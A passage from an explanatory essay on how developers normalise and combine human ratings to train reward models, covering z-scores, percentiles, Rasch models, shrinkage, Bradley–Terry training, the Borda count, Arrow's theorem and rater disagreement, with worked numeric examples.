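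Many projects use z-scores to prepare ratings of machine output. *LENS* (2022), a metric for simplified text, was trained on z-scores computed from ratings of 0 to 100, a practice from machine translation. *Neural networks for Text-to-Speech evaluation* (2026) converts ratings of synthetic speech to z-scores and then back to a scale from 1 to 5. The new scores fall between the original whole numbers, because a 4 from one rater and a 4 from another can become different values. The apparent precision comes from the raters' other scores, not from a closer judgement of the item.

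In *QoNext* (2025), more than 70 people rated chatbot answers from 1 to 5, in sessions of 54 answers each. The researchers converted the ratings to z-scores and averaged them for each experimental condition. This method needs raters to see a similar mix of good and bad answers, and they probably did, because each session used a random selection.

Z-scores also don't account for which texts answer the same question. In *ELQA* (2022), raters scored five answers to each question about English. If all five answers to a hard question are poor, even the best of them can get a negative z-score. This did little harm in the study because it compared five sources, each of which answered every question. It would matter more when comparing answers to different questions.

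Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies chance differences in the scores of raters who use little of the scale. A three-point change in reader 2's score moves the z-score by about 1.2, as much as a 40-point change in reader 1's score. If readers 2 and 3 were indifferent and their scores varied by chance, they would still outvote reader 1. If a rater gives every text the same score, the standard deviation is zero and the z-score is undefined.

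The result also depends on which other texts are in the set. Suppose all three readers also give a garbled page a score of 10. The average z-scores become +0.78 for P, +0.48 for R, +0.19 for Q and −1.45 for the garbled page. P moves from last to first, although no reader changed their scores for P, Q or R. The garbled page greatly increased the spread of readers 2 and 3's scores, so their small preference for Q now has less effect on the averages.

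*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay on combining preferences that have no common unit, notes that every normalisation either lets irrelevant options (those other than the two being compared) affect the result, lets one party decide everything, or sometimes picks an option that everyone likes less than another. It adds that any normalisation without the last two faults also rewards lying. With z-scores, a rater gains nothing by exaggerating every score, but can gain by misreporting one. Suppose a rater's honest scores are 60 for P, 50 for Q and 10 for R. The z-scores for P and Q then differ by 0.46. If the rater changes R to 55, the difference grows to 2.45, which gives the rater more than five times as much influence over whether P beats Q.

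### The argument for equal say

There is an ethical argument for letting reader 1's 80 points count for no more than reader 2's six. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, defend *variance normalisation*, which gives everyone's scores the same variance. Equal variances mean equal standard deviations, so this has the same effect as using z-scores. They write mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but comparing the strength of two people's preferences is the same formal problem.

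Cotton-Barratt and colleagues start from the *principle of equal say*, which holds that if a person thinks two theories equally likely to be right, each should have equal influence over the person's decisions. They argue that some normalisation methods capture equal say better than others, whereas Amartya Sen and others had suggested that any choice between methods would be arbitrary. They make the principle precise in two ways, and variance normalisation is the only method they consider that follows from reasonable assumptions in both. They call their conclusion tentative.

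A popular alternative, *range normalisation*, rescales each reader's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It gives the same order as z-scores in the running example, but the scaling depends entirely on the reader's lowest and highest scores. Suppose a reader scores 50 texts at 50 and another 50 at 60. Adding one text with a score of 0 increases the range from 10 to 60, so the reader's preference for the better texts loses five sixths of its weight. With z-scores it loses about a third, because the standard deviation rises from 5 to about 7.4.

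According to Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, normalisation could have any of three aims. These have quite different implications for reader 1:

- It could be a claim about the facts, in which case all three readers cared equally about the texts.
- It could be a rule of fairness. Reader 1 may have felt more, but shouldn't get more influence because of it.
- It could be a practical convention for people whose feelings can't be compared at all.

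The factual claim is the hardest to defend, because nothing in the scores supports it. Fairness is a better reason, and it arguably applies more naturally to readers than to moral theories. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider the objection that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. However, fairness matters only if the reward is meant to settle a disagreement between readers. A developer who wants to know how much feeling a text evokes would lose some of that information by giving every reader's scores the same spread.

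Developers who use z-scores also have to decide which texts to include when calculating a rater's spread. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish *narrow* normalisation, which equalises the spread separately for each decision, from *broad* normalisation, which equalises it across all the decisions someone might face. They favour broad normalisation because the narrow version can lead to choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, and can't reflect that one decision matters more to someone than another. Broad normalisation can account for a reader who cares a great deal about the wording of a condolence letter and very little about that of a notice.

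For example, three readers judge three pairs of texts. In each pair, two readers prefer one text by 1 point, and the third, a different reader each time, prefers the other by 10 points. If a developer normalises each pair separately, all preferences count equally and the majority's choice wins every time. Each reader then gains 1 point twice and loses 10 once, so all three would have been better off with the opposite choices. If the developer normalises across all three pairs instead, the 10-point preferences win, because the readers' scores have equal spreads overall and strong preferences still count for more than weak ones.

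The broad version has such problems too. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalisation can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory under consideration.

### Percentiles and the normal curve

Z-scores leave the shape of each rater's score distribution unchanged. If a rater gives mostly top marks and a few very low ones, the z-scores will be lopsided in the same way. Percentiles also remove differences in shape between raters, because they keep only the order of each rater's scores.

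Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonEdit*, used percentiles to train a reward model. Five trained raters scored 113,898 pieces of text in which AI models assessed edited images. They gave each text marks from 1 to 5 for logic, accuracy and usefulness. Chen and colleagues dropped one rater, who gave mostly high marks with almost no variation. They then converted the others' marks in four steps:

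1. For each rater, find the share of all their marks that are at or below each mark.
2. Replace each mark with the midpoint between its own share and the share for the mark below.
3. Average these midpoints across the raters who scored the text.
4. Find the point on a standard normal curve that has this proportion of the curve below it, and use that as the reward.

The table applies the first two steps to a generous rater and a strict one.

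| Mark | Generous rater: share of marks | Midpoint | Strict rater: share of marks | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 5% | 7.5% | 30% | 35% |
| 3 | 10% | 15% | 30% | 65% |
| 4 | 30% | 35% | 15% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 50% | 75% | 5% | 97.5% |

The strict rater's 4 counts for more than the generous rater's 5. A text that gets these two marks has an average midpoint of 81.25%, which gives a reward of 0.89. In the running example, the method gives rewards of +0.28 to Q, 0 to R and −0.28 to P, which ranks them in the same order as the z-scores.

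Like z-scores, percentiles require raters to have seen comparable texts. This wasn't a problem for Chen and colleagues, because every rater scored every text. But percentiles also discard the size of the gaps between scores. If a developer adds fifty nearly identical notices to a set, the texts just above and just below them will end up with very different percentiles, even if readers find those two texts almost equally moving. And if most texts barely affect readers while a few move them deeply, a normal curve misrepresents their reactions.

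Chen and colleagues tested how well raters' converted scores matched one another. They describe percentiles as only slightly better than raw scores or z-scores on this test. Their raters already agreed fairly well before conversion, and they were judging the quality of reasoning, where there is more reason to expect agreement than with feelings.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Educational testing has a long history of adjusting for strict and lenient examiners. One of its standard tools, the *many-facet Rasch model*, estimates the quality of the texts and the habits of the raters at the same time. For each mark k on a rating scale, it assumes that

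log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality of the text − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for k

P(k) is the chance that the rater gives the text the mark k, and P(k − 1) is the chance of the mark just below. Difficulty is higher for criteria on which texts rarely do well, and severity is higher for harsher raters. The threshold is how hard it is to get from mark k − 1 to mark k.

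Suppose a text has a quality of 1 and both the difficulty and the threshold are 0. A rater with a severity of 0 who is deciding between a 3 and a 4 has a 73% chance of giving the 4. The chance falls to 50% with a severity of 1 and 27% with a severity of 2. The Bradley–Terry model uses the same logistic function, but there the probability depends on the difference in quality between two texts, while here it depends on the difference between a text's quality and a rater's severity.

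*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses a version of the model in which each rater has their own thresholds. A rater whose thresholds are far apart gives marks at the ends of the scale only to very good or very bad texts, a habit psychometricians call *centrality*. Because the model estimates the thresholds from the data, it doesn't have to assume that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

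The model uses other raters' scores for the same texts, so it can distinguish a harsh rater from a fair one who received poor texts. Subtracting each rater's mean treats both as harsh. The model can make this distinction only if raters score some of the same texts. If one group scores texts A to E and another scores F to J, lower scores for F to J could mean worse texts or harsher raters, and no calculation can determine which. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend about three to five raters per text, with enough overlap to connect all the raters.

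They tried the model on 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected to compare ways of summarising news articles. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. Most of the 19 sources of summaries were language models, some trained with human feedback. The others included human writers and a method that copied the first three sentences of the article.

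When two raters scored the same summary, their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Weighted kappa corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The values are low partly because raters gave so many 7s. Two raters gave the same mark for accuracy 68.5% of the time. Most raters were close to average in severity, but three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also stayed near the middle of the scale.

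The correction changed the ranking of the models. By raw averages, a model called T5 came first, followed by a model trained on human-written summaries and then one of four models trained with human feedback. After the correction, two of those four ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw averages can lead developers to choose the wrong system.

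Rater severity may not explain the whole change. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they rated, so a harsh rater should have lowered every source's average by a similar amount. A simpler model with no rater terms had already moved one of the human-feedback models from third place to second. The correction also relied on a separate Rasch model for each source, because a single model for all of them couldn't be estimated. Each model needs its own zero point, which makes it hard to compare quality between sources.

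Fitting the sources separately can also turn a rater's opinion of one source into a rater effect. Suppose a rater dislikes one model's summaries but is otherwise an average marker. A Rasch model fitted only to those summaries would treat the rater as severe and raise the source's estimated quality to compensate. The work had no independent measure of quality to check which ranking was right, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe it as a proof of concept. They also suggest using the estimates to find raters who need more training, which is less risky than changing the scores.

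For evoked emotion, the model has the same limitation as simpler methods, because it describes a reader whom most texts leave unmoved as severe.

### Shrinking uncertain corrections

A rater who has scored only a few texts gives little evidence about their habits. If their scores are 20 points below average, they may be harsh, or they may have had a few unusual reactions. *Shrinkage* deals with this by making only part of the correction:

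estimate = w × rater's own value + (1 − w) × average value for all raters

w = τ² / (τ² + V)

The value can be an offset or a slope. τ² is the variance of the true values across raters, and V is the variance of the error in this rater's own estimate. The weight w is close to 1 if raters differ a lot and the estimate is precise, and close to 0 if raters are similar or the estimate is mostly noise.

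For example, suppose offsets have a variance of 100, so they are typically about 10 points, and each rating has a noise variance of 400. With n ratings, V is 400/n.

| Ratings from this rater | V | Weight | Correction if the rater seems 20 points harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.2 | 4 points |
| 4 | 100 | 0.5 | 10 points |
| 36 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 18 points |

With four ratings, ignoring the rater's offset gives an average squared error of 100, and so does making the full correction. Making half the correction reduces it to 50.

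Shrinkage is especially useful for estimated slopes that are wrongly close to zero. The spread and typical error of the slopes in Benjamin and colleagues' well-being survey imply giving about equal weight to a rater's own slope and the average slope. If the average is 1, an estimated slope of 0.2 would become 0.6. Dividing by 0.6 instead of 0.2 would make the gaps between the rater's scores about 1.7 times as large, rather than five times.

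Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, a single-author workshop paper, applied shrinkage to reward models. The method first trains one reward model on everyone's preferences. It then fits a line for each rater,

rater's score = slope × predicted reward + offset

and shrinks both the slope and the offset towards the average. The reward model itself doesn't change. Raj uses the lines to predict each rater's scores. To put scores on a common scale, a developer would use the line in reverse, subtracting the offset and dividing by the slope.

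The main test used PRISM, the collection of chatbot ratings in which Ghafouri and colleagues found many inconsistent scores. Raj fitted lines for 1,394 people who gave at least six ratings, then predicted ratings left out of the fitting.

| Method | Typical error on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| The same line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| A separate line with shrinkage | 23.33 |

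Fitting a separate line for each person, with shrinkage, reduced the error by 8.58% compared with using the same line for everyone. The typical error fell by about two points, to 23. Most of that improvement came from the separate lines, and shrinkage added 0.4 points. In a stricter test that held out whole conversations, the reduction was 5.88%, compared with 8.13% for a competing method that groups similar users.

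Most of the improvement on PRISM came from correcting offsets, which alone reduced the error by 7.46%, compared with 0.74% for correcting slopes alone. The gain from offsets remained even when Raj shuffled the predicted rewards so that they no longer matched the texts. That makes sense, because knowing that someone usually gives high scores helps to predict their next score whatever the text is. On PluriHarms, the set of harm ratings, correcting both reduced the error by 9.66%, but correcting either one alone increased it.

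Compared with ignoring a rater's habits, shrinkage made predictions worse for raters with about three ratings and better for those with five or more. Without shrinkage, separate lines needed about 20 ratings per rater to match that baseline. In theory, shrinkage with the right weight should never do worse than the baseline on average, so the poor result at three ratings suggests that the method estimates its own uncertainty inaccurately.

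The correction did not change the accuracy of predicted preferences, which was 68.34% with and without it, because a line with a positive slope always gives the higher score to the text with the higher reward. If two texts have rewards of 1.2 and 0.7, a rater with a slope of 10 and an offset of 50 should score them 62 and 57, and a rater with a slope of 3 and an offset of 20 should score them 23.6 and 22.1. Both raters prefer the first text. To predict that two readers will disagree about which text is better, a developer needs a reward model whose rewards depend on the reader.

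The correction can still affect training methods that use the size of a reward gap. Raj found that the average Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%, but the loss on a typical pair barely changed. Raj attributes the gain to a minority of raters with unusual offsets, but an offset cancels when one of a rater's scores is subtracted from another, so differences in slope seem a more likely explanation.

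Shrinkage improved predictions for 71.9% of raters and made them worse for 28.1%. It pulls raters with little data most strongly towards the average, which is a mistake if they really use the scale unusually. Raj warns that these raters may disproportionately belong to under-represented groups, and recommends checking how the method affects minorities. Background information isn't a good substitute for more ratings. Of six characteristics, including age, education and region, only gender was clearly related to people's offsets, and it explained 1.8% of the variation.

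In another experiment, the method failed badly with some base models. Raj used the HelpSteer2 ratings, which don't identify individual raters, and treated the five qualities they measure as five raters. When the reward model was trained to predict coherence, shrinkage reduced the error for coherence by 42% with Phi-3-medium but increased it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. The Llama and Yi reward models each gave nearly the same prediction for every reply, which makes it hard to estimate a slope, although Raj doesn't claim to have shown that this caused the failure. The experiment involved no differences between people, and the method helped with all three reward models that Raj tested on PRISM and PluriHarms.

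The method also assumes that habits and errors roughly follow a normal distribution. On MultiPref, where people express preferences on a five-point scale, Raj's formula predicted a benefit of 18%, but the actual benefit was 0.5%.

### Using raters' explanations

All these methods infer a rater's habits from numbers. Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, also used raters' written explanations. Eight crowdworkers judged how completely a set of answers covered the relevant information in a news article. They chose one of four labels (complete, missing minor information, missing major information or missing everything) and explained their choice. An explanation may reveal when two raters mean the same thing but choose different labels, or choose the same label for different reasons.

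GPT-4 then converted the labels for missing minor and missing major information to scores from 0 to 100. The two extreme labels kept fixed scores of 100 and 0, because raters' explanations for them rarely contained enough detail to refine the score. Each time, GPT-4 received the article, the label, the rater's explanation, any sentences the rater had listed as missing, and a scoring guide. The guide set deductions of 5 to 30 points for missing minor details and at least 40 for missing a major part of the answer.

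To test the scores, three experts used the same guide to convert 145 judgements by hand. The table shows how far each method's scores were from the experts' average.

| Method | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| Fixed scores of 100, 70, 30 and 0 for the four labels | 10.1 |
| GPT-4 with explanations but no scoring guide | 12.9 |
| GPT-4 with explanations and the guide | 8.1 |
| GPT-4's average score for each label, using the guide | 8.4 |

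The scoring guide made a large difference. Without it, GPT-4 did worse than the fixed scores. The explanations of individual judgements seem to have mattered less. Giving each judgement GPT-4's average score for its label was nearly as accurate as scoring each explanation separately. Most of the gain therefore came from choosing better values for the two middle labels, which doesn't correct for differences between raters.

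Agreement between raters also stayed about the same, with a rank correlation of 0.33 before the conversion and 0.32 after. Wadhwa and colleagues consider this a success because they wanted finer scores that preserved real disagreements. But the result is not evidence that the method removed differences in how raters used the labels.

The approach assumes that there is a correct answer even when raters disagree. When the raters are judging completeness, the scorer can check an explanation against the article. When they are rating evoked emotion, a reader might explain a score of 80 by writing "I had to put it down for a while", which conveys the strength of the feeling better than the number does. But some people describe mild feelings dramatically and others describe grief in a few flat words, so a model that scores their explanations would still have to account for how each reader uses language.

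## Combining readers who react differently

Even if ten points stand for the same amount of feeling in every reader, people will still react differently to the same text, so a developer needs a rule for combining their reactions into one value. The developer can't find that rule by measuring better, because the choice depends on whose reactions ought to count.

### Mean, median and minimum

If the scores in the running example are comparable, three simple rules choose three different texts.

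| | P (elegy) | Q (cheerful note) | R (notice) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 63.7 | 41.0 | 52.3 | P |
| Median | 52 | 55 | 52 | Q |
| Lowest score | 49 | 10 | 50 | R |

The mean weights readers in proportion to the size of their reactions, so reader 1's strong preference for P decides the result. It requires differences between scores to be comparable across readers.

The median uses only the middle score for each text. Reader 1 could lower P's score from 90 to 53 without changing the result. This protects the reward against a careless rater, but it also ignores a sincere reader who feels strongly. The median requires comparable levels, because finding the middle score means comparing different readers' scores. Suppose all of reader 2's scores are 20 points too low. Correcting them raises P's median to 72 and leaves the other two medians unchanged, so P wins. The same correction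 wouldn't affect the order of the means. The median doesn't need equal intervals, though. With an odd number of readers, applying the same order-preserving change to everyone's scores never changes the winner.

The *maximin* rule chooses the text with the highest minimum rating. It counts only the reader whom each text affects least, so it also needs rating levels to be comparable across readers, but it doesn't need equal intervals between them. Here R beats P by one point, so a small rating error could reverse the result. With hundreds of readers, almost every text will have someone who barely reacts to it, and the rule will barely distinguish between texts.

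A developer can apply the same idea to groups instead of individuals. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) discusses a method by Ramesh and colleagues that prioritizes the groups with the highest cumulative loss. That loss measures how badly the trained model fits a group's preferences, so prioritizing these groups isn't quite the same as helping the readers who feel worst.

### Fitting one reward to everyone's choices

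Developers who train on comparisons don't choose any of these rules explicitly. In the running example, readers 2 and 3 both rank Q first, R second and P third, while reader 1 ranks them in the opposite order. Two of the three readers therefore prefer Q to R, R to P and Q to P. The Bradley–Terry model fits these choices best with rewards of +0.47 for Q, 0 for R and −0.47 for P.

| Comparison | Share of readers | Share predicted by the fit |
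|---|---|---|
| Q over R | 67% | 61% |
| R over P | 67% | 61% |
| Q over P | 67% | 72% |

No set of rewards can match all three shares, because the reward gap between Q and P must equal the sum of the other two gaps. The fitted rewards are therefore a compromise, with Q highest. As before, the strength of reader 1's reaction has no effect.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that this kind of training ranks texts by their *Borda count*. A text's Borda count is the chance that a randomly chosen reader prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. In the example, this is 67% for Q, 50% for R and 33% for P. The theorem assumes unlimited data, an equal number of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can give each text any reward.

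The proof is short:

1. The best-fitting rewards are those where changing any text's reward slightly no longer reduces the loss.
2. With the Bradley–Terry loss, this happens when each text's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Q's predicted shares are 61% and 72%, which add up to the same total as its two actual shares of 67%.
3. A text's predicted wins rise with its reward, so the text with more actual wins must have the higher reward.

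*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equality in step 2 to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who found it before Bradley and Terry did.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count amounts to replacing each reader's score for a text with its percentile among that reader's scores, then averaging the percentiles. Pooling comparisons therefore orders texts in much the same way as the percentile method in the previous section, even if the developer didn't intend to normalise the scores. Very strong reactions lose influence because a reader's favourite text gets the same top percentile however much the reader likes it.

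Training on readers' pooled preferences can rank replies differently from their average scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant raises a reply's score by 10 points for the 20% of users who need the information and lowers it by 1 point for everyone else. The average score rises by 1.2 points, but 80% of users prefer the reply without the grant information, so pooled training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

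Whether this is a fault depends on the case. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous. They show that, except for some unusual distributions, the Borda count and the average agree if readers' departures from each text's average are independent and follow the same distribution for every text. This condition fails when some texts divide readers more than others, as P and Q do compared with R.

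They also prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. In the running example, for instance, if reader 1 had given P, Q and R scores of 58, 52 and 55, every comparison would have had the same result, but Q would have had the highest average.

### How another text can change the winner

The Borda count also depends on which texts are compared. Suppose five readers score texts A, B and C, where C is a clumsier version of B.

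| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three readers | 80 | 50 | 40 |
| Each of two readers | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Mean | 64 | 54 | 44 |
| Borda count | 60% | 70% | 20% |

A has the highest mean, and a majority prefers it to each of the other texts. But all five readers prefer B to C, which gives B the highest Borda count. In the Bradley–Terry fit, B's reward is about 0.31 above A's. If the developer removes C, A's reward is 0.41 above B's, even though no reader has changed their mind about either text.

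Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular problem for language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer. The reward may then depend on how many versions of each answer happen to be in the sample. Developers can easily remove exact copies, but near-copies are harder to identify.

Readers can also change which text wins by misreporting their preferences. If two of the three who prefer A claim to like C better than B, B's Borda count falls to 50% and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that pooled training gives people a reason to do this. Paid raters may not care which text wins, but users might if their reactions train a chatbot they rely on.

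According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda count favours texts that most people find acceptable over texts that some love and others hate, and a common criticism is that this rewards blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests it could explain why some models feel like "the safe average". This is a serious drawback for a developer who wants moving texts, since a frank elegy is likely to divide its readers. But a compromise doesn't always win under the Borda count. In the running example, R is every reader's second choice but still loses to Q, which reader 1 scored at 10.

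Some developers first replace readers' choices on each pair with the majority's choice, then fit the rewards. Halpern and colleagues explain that this produces the *Copeland rule*, which ranks texts by how many others they beat in a majority vote. A would win among the five readers, and Q would still win in the running example. But this method treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous vote.

### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

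Majority votes don't always produce a ranking. Suppose three new readers have these preferences:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 4 | P | Q | R |
| Reader 5 | Q | R | P |
| Reader 6 | R | P | Q |

Two of the three readers prefer P to Q, two prefer Q to R, and two prefer R to P. Whichever text the developer chooses, a majority prefers another. The Bradley–Terry fit gives all three texts the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair, although the actual split is two to one.

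In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this difficulty isn't specific to majority voting. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) sets out the conditions he placed on a rule for combining rankings:

- The rule works for any set of individual rankings.
- It produces a complete ranking without cycles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the combined ranking puts A above B.
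- The combined order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow showed that with three or more options, the only rules that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail. Majority voting fails because it can produce cycles. The Borda count violates the last condition, as adding C to the five-reader example showed.

Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings, so a developer can avoid it by averaging readers' scores if those scores are comparable. The mean then satisfies the equivalent conditions without a dictator, because the order of two texts depends only on their own scores. The theorem also requires a rule to handle every possible set of rankings, and real disagreements may be more orderly. If readers differ only in how sad they like a text to be, and each likes a text less the further it is from their ideal, majority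 votes among an odd number of readers will never produce a cycle. The theorem doesn't show how common cycles are or that all imperfect rules are equally bad.

### When the reward model is too simple

The Borda result assumes that a reward model can give any text any reward. Real reward models calculate rewards from features of the text, which restricts the possible rankings. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, examined the effect of this restriction on two requirements:

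- *Pareto optimality:* if every reader prefers A to B, A gets the higher reward.
- *Pairwise majority consistency:* if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair and the reward model can produce it, the rewards follow that ranking.

Without the restriction, the Borda count meets the first requirement but not the second. Ge and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry training can violate both when the reward is *linear*, meaning a weighted sum of the text's features.

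In a version of their example, text has two features, humour and clarity. Two thirds of readers value both equally, and the other third dislike humour and don't care about clarity.

| | Humour | Clarity | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text X | 2 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Text Y | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Text Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As in the running example, two thirds of readers rank the texts X, Y, Z and the rest rank them in reverse, so the rewards are 0.47 apart. A weight of 0.47 on humour and zero on clarity produces these rewards. Suppose someone revises Z so that it loses a very small amount of humour and gains twice that amount of clarity. Both groups prefer the revised version, but its reward is lower because clarity has no weight.

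Ge and colleagues show that this kind of error can persist even when the training data include everyone's preference for the revised text, because the two versions differ so little that ranking them wrongly barely affects the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain that disagreement between readers limits how large the weights can grow, so training divides a limited total between features. The most common comparisons and those between the most dissimilar texts have the most influence on that division.

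A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. They also prove that linear rewards are Pareto optimal in an idealised case where the compared texts differ equally in all directions and by the same amount. Even then, the rewards may not follow a consistent majority.

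Another option is to change the rule. Ge and colleagues designed one that ranks texts from the top down. It fills each position with the text that has the most majority wins, provided that a linear reward can produce the resulting ranking and that the ranking respects every unanimous preference. This rule meets both requirements. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a practical algorithm that also accepts incomplete preferences and cycles, and reports fewer violations than linear Bradley–Terry training. These proofs show that violations are possible, but not how often a large reward model would rank a text above one that every reader prefers.

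### How much average benefit training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how far training on pooled comparisons can fall below the best possible average utility. In their model, each reader has a utility between 0 and 1 for every text, which measures how good the text is for that reader. *Distortion* is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the trained policy's average utility, for the population of readers that makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 2 means that training can lose half of the achievable average utility.

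In their model, each reader's choices follow a separate Bradley–Terry formula:

P(reader prefers A to B) = σ(c · [u(A) − u(B)])

Here u is the reader's utility, and a higher c means that readers choose the better text more reliably. The data therefore reflect how strongly readers feel, but only up to a point, because no reader can choose the preferred text more than 100% of the time.

Suppose c is 5. For 20% of readers, text A has a utility of 1 and all other texts have 0. For the remaining 80%, A has 0 and the others have 0.1. The minority choose A over another text 99% of the time, and the majority choose it 38% of the time. A therefore wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, and so does every other text. But A's average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the others. If each reader provides only one comparison, nothing in the data distinguishes A, so a method that has to choose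 among many texts will probably miss it.

Gölz and colleagues proved that with one comparison per reader, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(c / 2) · (1 + e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−c))

RLHF follows the Borda count when nothing limits how far the policy can move. They proved that the Borda count's distortion is at most the square of this number.

| c | Reliability when utilities differ by 1 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for the Borda count |
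|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The worst case gets worse as readers choose more reliably (higher c). A reader with a mild preference then chooses almost as consistently as one with a strong preference, so the comparisons contain less information about how strong each preference is.

If the policy must stay close to its starting model, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with c. This happens when most comparisons involve texts that the policy is very unlikely to write, because the rewards then fit those comparisons well but may misrank the texts the policy can write. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) predicts that the Borda count will do better when the compared texts resemble what the starting model writes.

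*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the lowest possible distortion with or without this limit. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons, without first giving each text a reward. For readers 4 to 6, whose preferences form a cycle, it would write each of P, Q and R a third of the time. All these figures are for the worst case, so they don't show how much a typical training run loses.

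### Why raters disagree

If most disagreement came from carelessness, a developer's choice of rule for combining ratings would matter less. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined individual raters' choices in two collections of chatbot replies. In MultiPref, four people had compared each pair of replies. In HelpSteer2, each reply had three to five ratings, and the study included the pairs that the collection's creators had dropped because raters disagreed too much. After setting aside pairs where raters had at most slight preferences, the researchers found that raters disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

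They then read samples of these pairs and identified ten causes of disagreement, in four classes. A pair could have more than one cause.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | Replies interpret the request differently | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
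| | What the chatbot is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| | One reply complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both replies refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or broken text in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Aesthetic taste is the closest of these to evoked emotion. One example is a request for a refried beans recipe in the style of Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky", where neither reply is objectively correct. Taste would probably matter more if raters were judging elegies, since most users in these collections wanted information or practical help.

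Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences instead of rating errors. They may overstate the role of preferences, because they inferred the causes from the texts and didn't ask the raters. If a rater clicked at random on a pair where one reply was much longer, the researchers could easily have attributed the disagreement to length. Ghafouri and colleagues found that some raters were inconsistent, which suggests that some answers don't express a preference.

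The researchers also trained reward models on this data, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, to see whether they would be less confident about pairs that people disagreed about. The table shows the average probability the reward models gave to whichever reply they scored higher.

| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority choices | MultiPref, all choices | HelpSteer2, majority choices | HelpSteer2, all choices |
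|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rater opposed the majority | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Raters disagreed | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Most raters saw a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |

The models were about as confident when raters disagreed as when nobody opposed the majority. Training on every rater's choice made them less confident about both kinds of pair, so their confidence still didn't distinguish the two. The models apparently hadn't learned to tell from the texts which pairs would divide people. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't prevent them from showing this difference, since it can assign a probability of 50% to one pair and 95% to another.

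Models trained to predict HelpSteer2's ratings did slightly better overall. With majority labels, their predicted scores for two responses differed by 0.81 points when nobody opposed the majority and by 0.71 when raters disagreed. But when raters had strong preferences in opposite directions, the difference was 0.83. A policy trained on these rewards has as much incentive to satisfy one side of a strong disagreement as to do what everyone wants.

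### What gives a rater's reaction its weight

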